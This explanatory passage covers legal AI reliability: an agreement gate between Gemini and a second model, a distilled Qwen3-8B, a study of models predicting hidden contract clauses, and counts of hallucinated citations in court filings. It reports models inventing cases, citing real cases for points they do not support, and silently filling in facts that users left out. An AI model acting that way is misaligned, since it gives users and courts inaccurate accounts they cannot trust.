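Demir also tested an "agreement gate", which accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gives the same one. All other items go to a person for review. On the 3,720 items used for this comparison, the results were:

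| | Correct outcomes | Wrong citations | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 78.5% | 18.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini with the gate | 78.0% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

(Sending an item for review counts as correct if the right holding was missing.)

The gate halved wrong citations for about 1% more money, but it quadrupled needless reviews. It is worth using if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a needless review. That seems a safe assumption in law, where courts have fined lawyers for wrong citations and a needless review takes only the time to look something up. But the gate can't catch errors that both models share.

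Many law firms can't send client documents to an outside company, so Demir also trained Qwen3-8B, a model that runs on a firm's own computer. Demir trained it to reproduce Jev's probabilities on 10,000 items, without using the right answers. Training took 90 minutes on one workstation graphics card and raised accuracy from 44% to 64%, the same as Jev's on the version with missing holdings.

Before this training, Qwen's rate of wrong picks was only 22%, lower than that of any model in the first table, because it abstained on 58% of the items that had a right holding. After the training, wrong picks rose to 31% and needless abstentions fell to 25%, both close to Jev's rates. Training on the right answers instead gave higher accuracy (75%) but also more wrong picks (38%). The copy of Jev repeats Jev's mistakes, so a firm would need to test it on the firm's own cases.

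A multiple-choice question that omits the correct holding only approximates a question on which the law is silent. The cited case still has a holding, and the model could find it by reading the case. If no court has ruled on a point, there is no such case to read, and the model isn't given "none of these" as an option. It would have to search the case law, report that it found no ruling, and explain how a court might decide.

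### Predicting what the parties would have agreed

When a contract is missing a term, American courts often try to supply the one the parties would have chosen. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) tested whether language models can predict that term. Arbel and Hoffman took three real contracts, hid one clause in each and described a dispute that the clause would have settled. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes.

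One contract was between a booking agency and a musician who cancelled a concert after a fall. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the concert didn't take place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Across the three contracts, members of the public chose the right outcome 55% of the time, lawyers nearly 60%, and six language models 88%. On 119 other recent contracts, the models were right 87% of the time.

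Much of this success didn't depend on reading the contract. When the models were given only the contract's title, the dispute and the four options, they scored 68%. Random guessing gives 25%, so about two-thirds of their advantage over chance came from general expectations about such deals. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%.

The models were similarly weak when the parties had departed from custom. Among the 119 contracts, they were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual rule and 60% when it reversed that rule. In a further test with yes-or-no questions, providing the contract raised accuracy on the hardest disputes from 26% to 49%, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

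Models could also get the main outcome right and miss an important detail. In a dispute over unsold bottles, they correctly predicted in 84 runs that the buyer had to pay, but they never gave the right price. In nearly all of those runs, they chose the price printed elsewhere in the contract. The hidden clause allowed the seller to charge either the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage.

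The case for using such predictions is that courts have to fill the gap anyway, often with little more than the judge's sense of what is reasonable. A contract's clauses depend on one another, so the written ones provide evidence about the missing one. Arbel and Hoffman want judges to keep deciding cases, but propose letting each side submit a prediction as evidence if it discloses the model, version and prompt, so that the other side can run its own. The parties could also name a model in the contract, so that neither could choose a favourable one after a dispute arises.

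A hidden clause differs from a missing one because the parties had agreed on it, and other clauses may refer to it. The musician's contract, for example, states elsewhere that a cancellation doesn't affect the agency's right to commission. Where the parties never reached agreement, there may be nothing to recover.

Arbel and Hoffman accept that their method suits some gaps in contracts better than others. The parties may have had a shared understanding but thought it too costly to write down, or they may never have considered the problem. In both cases, the rest of the contract is evidence of what they would have chosen. But if they deliberately left the point open because they couldn't agree, a prediction would give one side a term it didn't win in the negotiations. The experiments never offered "the parties didn't settle this" as an answer, so they can't show whether models recognise deliberate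 gaps.

Critics also worry that the answer depends on the wording of the prompt. Agreement among several models offers only limited reassurance, because they tend to make the same mistakes. All six models got the same five of the 119 contracts wrong, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer.

A model should also label its predictions. For the flour contract, it might add that mills usually deliver within two weeks, but it should present this as a claim about the trade, separate from what the contract states and what the law requires.

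### Legal research tools and court filings

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 whether particular federal cases were real, and none of the four ever abstained. Many of the models did abstain when asked to quote from a case. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that hallucination rates across the 2024 study's questions ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

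Commercial tools that search legal databases before answering did better. In an audit by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, which Demir cites, such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. The audit first appeared in 2024, so the products it tested are now old. However, newer models do not always hallucinate less. In a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), which Demir also cites, GPT-5.1 produced hallucinated citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

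On October 19, 2026, Damien Charlotin's public database listed 2,203 court matters involving hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Like the archivists' reports, these counts don't give a failure rate.

In 933 of the matters (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. One filing can contain both this error and an invented authority, so the remaining 58% is not the share with invented authorities.

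Both errors can occur when someone asks for a ruling that doesn't exist. Suppose a tenant wants a case holding that permission to keep a dog covers rabbits, and no court has held this. A model might invent a case, which anyone can discover by looking up its name. It might instead cite a real case about dogs as if it covered rabbits. Someone would have to read the opinion to find that error, so the database probably misses more errors of this second kind.

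*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should therefore check whether an authority exists and whether it supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date. The proposal also covers cases where a model has shown that authority is unavailable, so a well-supported report of silence could count in the model's favour. In a good reply to the tenant, the model would report that its search found no ruling on rabbits, then give the nearest case on dogs, labelled as an analogy.

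Sometimes the law has an answer, but the user's question leaves out the facts needed to find it. Lou and Shin point out that legal benchmarks use questions that lawyers have already organized, while people without lawyers often omit important facts. At least one side had no lawyer in 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019. They also cite tests not specific to law in which models silently filled in omitted details 41% of the time. If the bakery doesn't mention that it is in Ohio, a model can still report that the contract gives no delivery date, but it should ask where the bakery is before stating which law applies.
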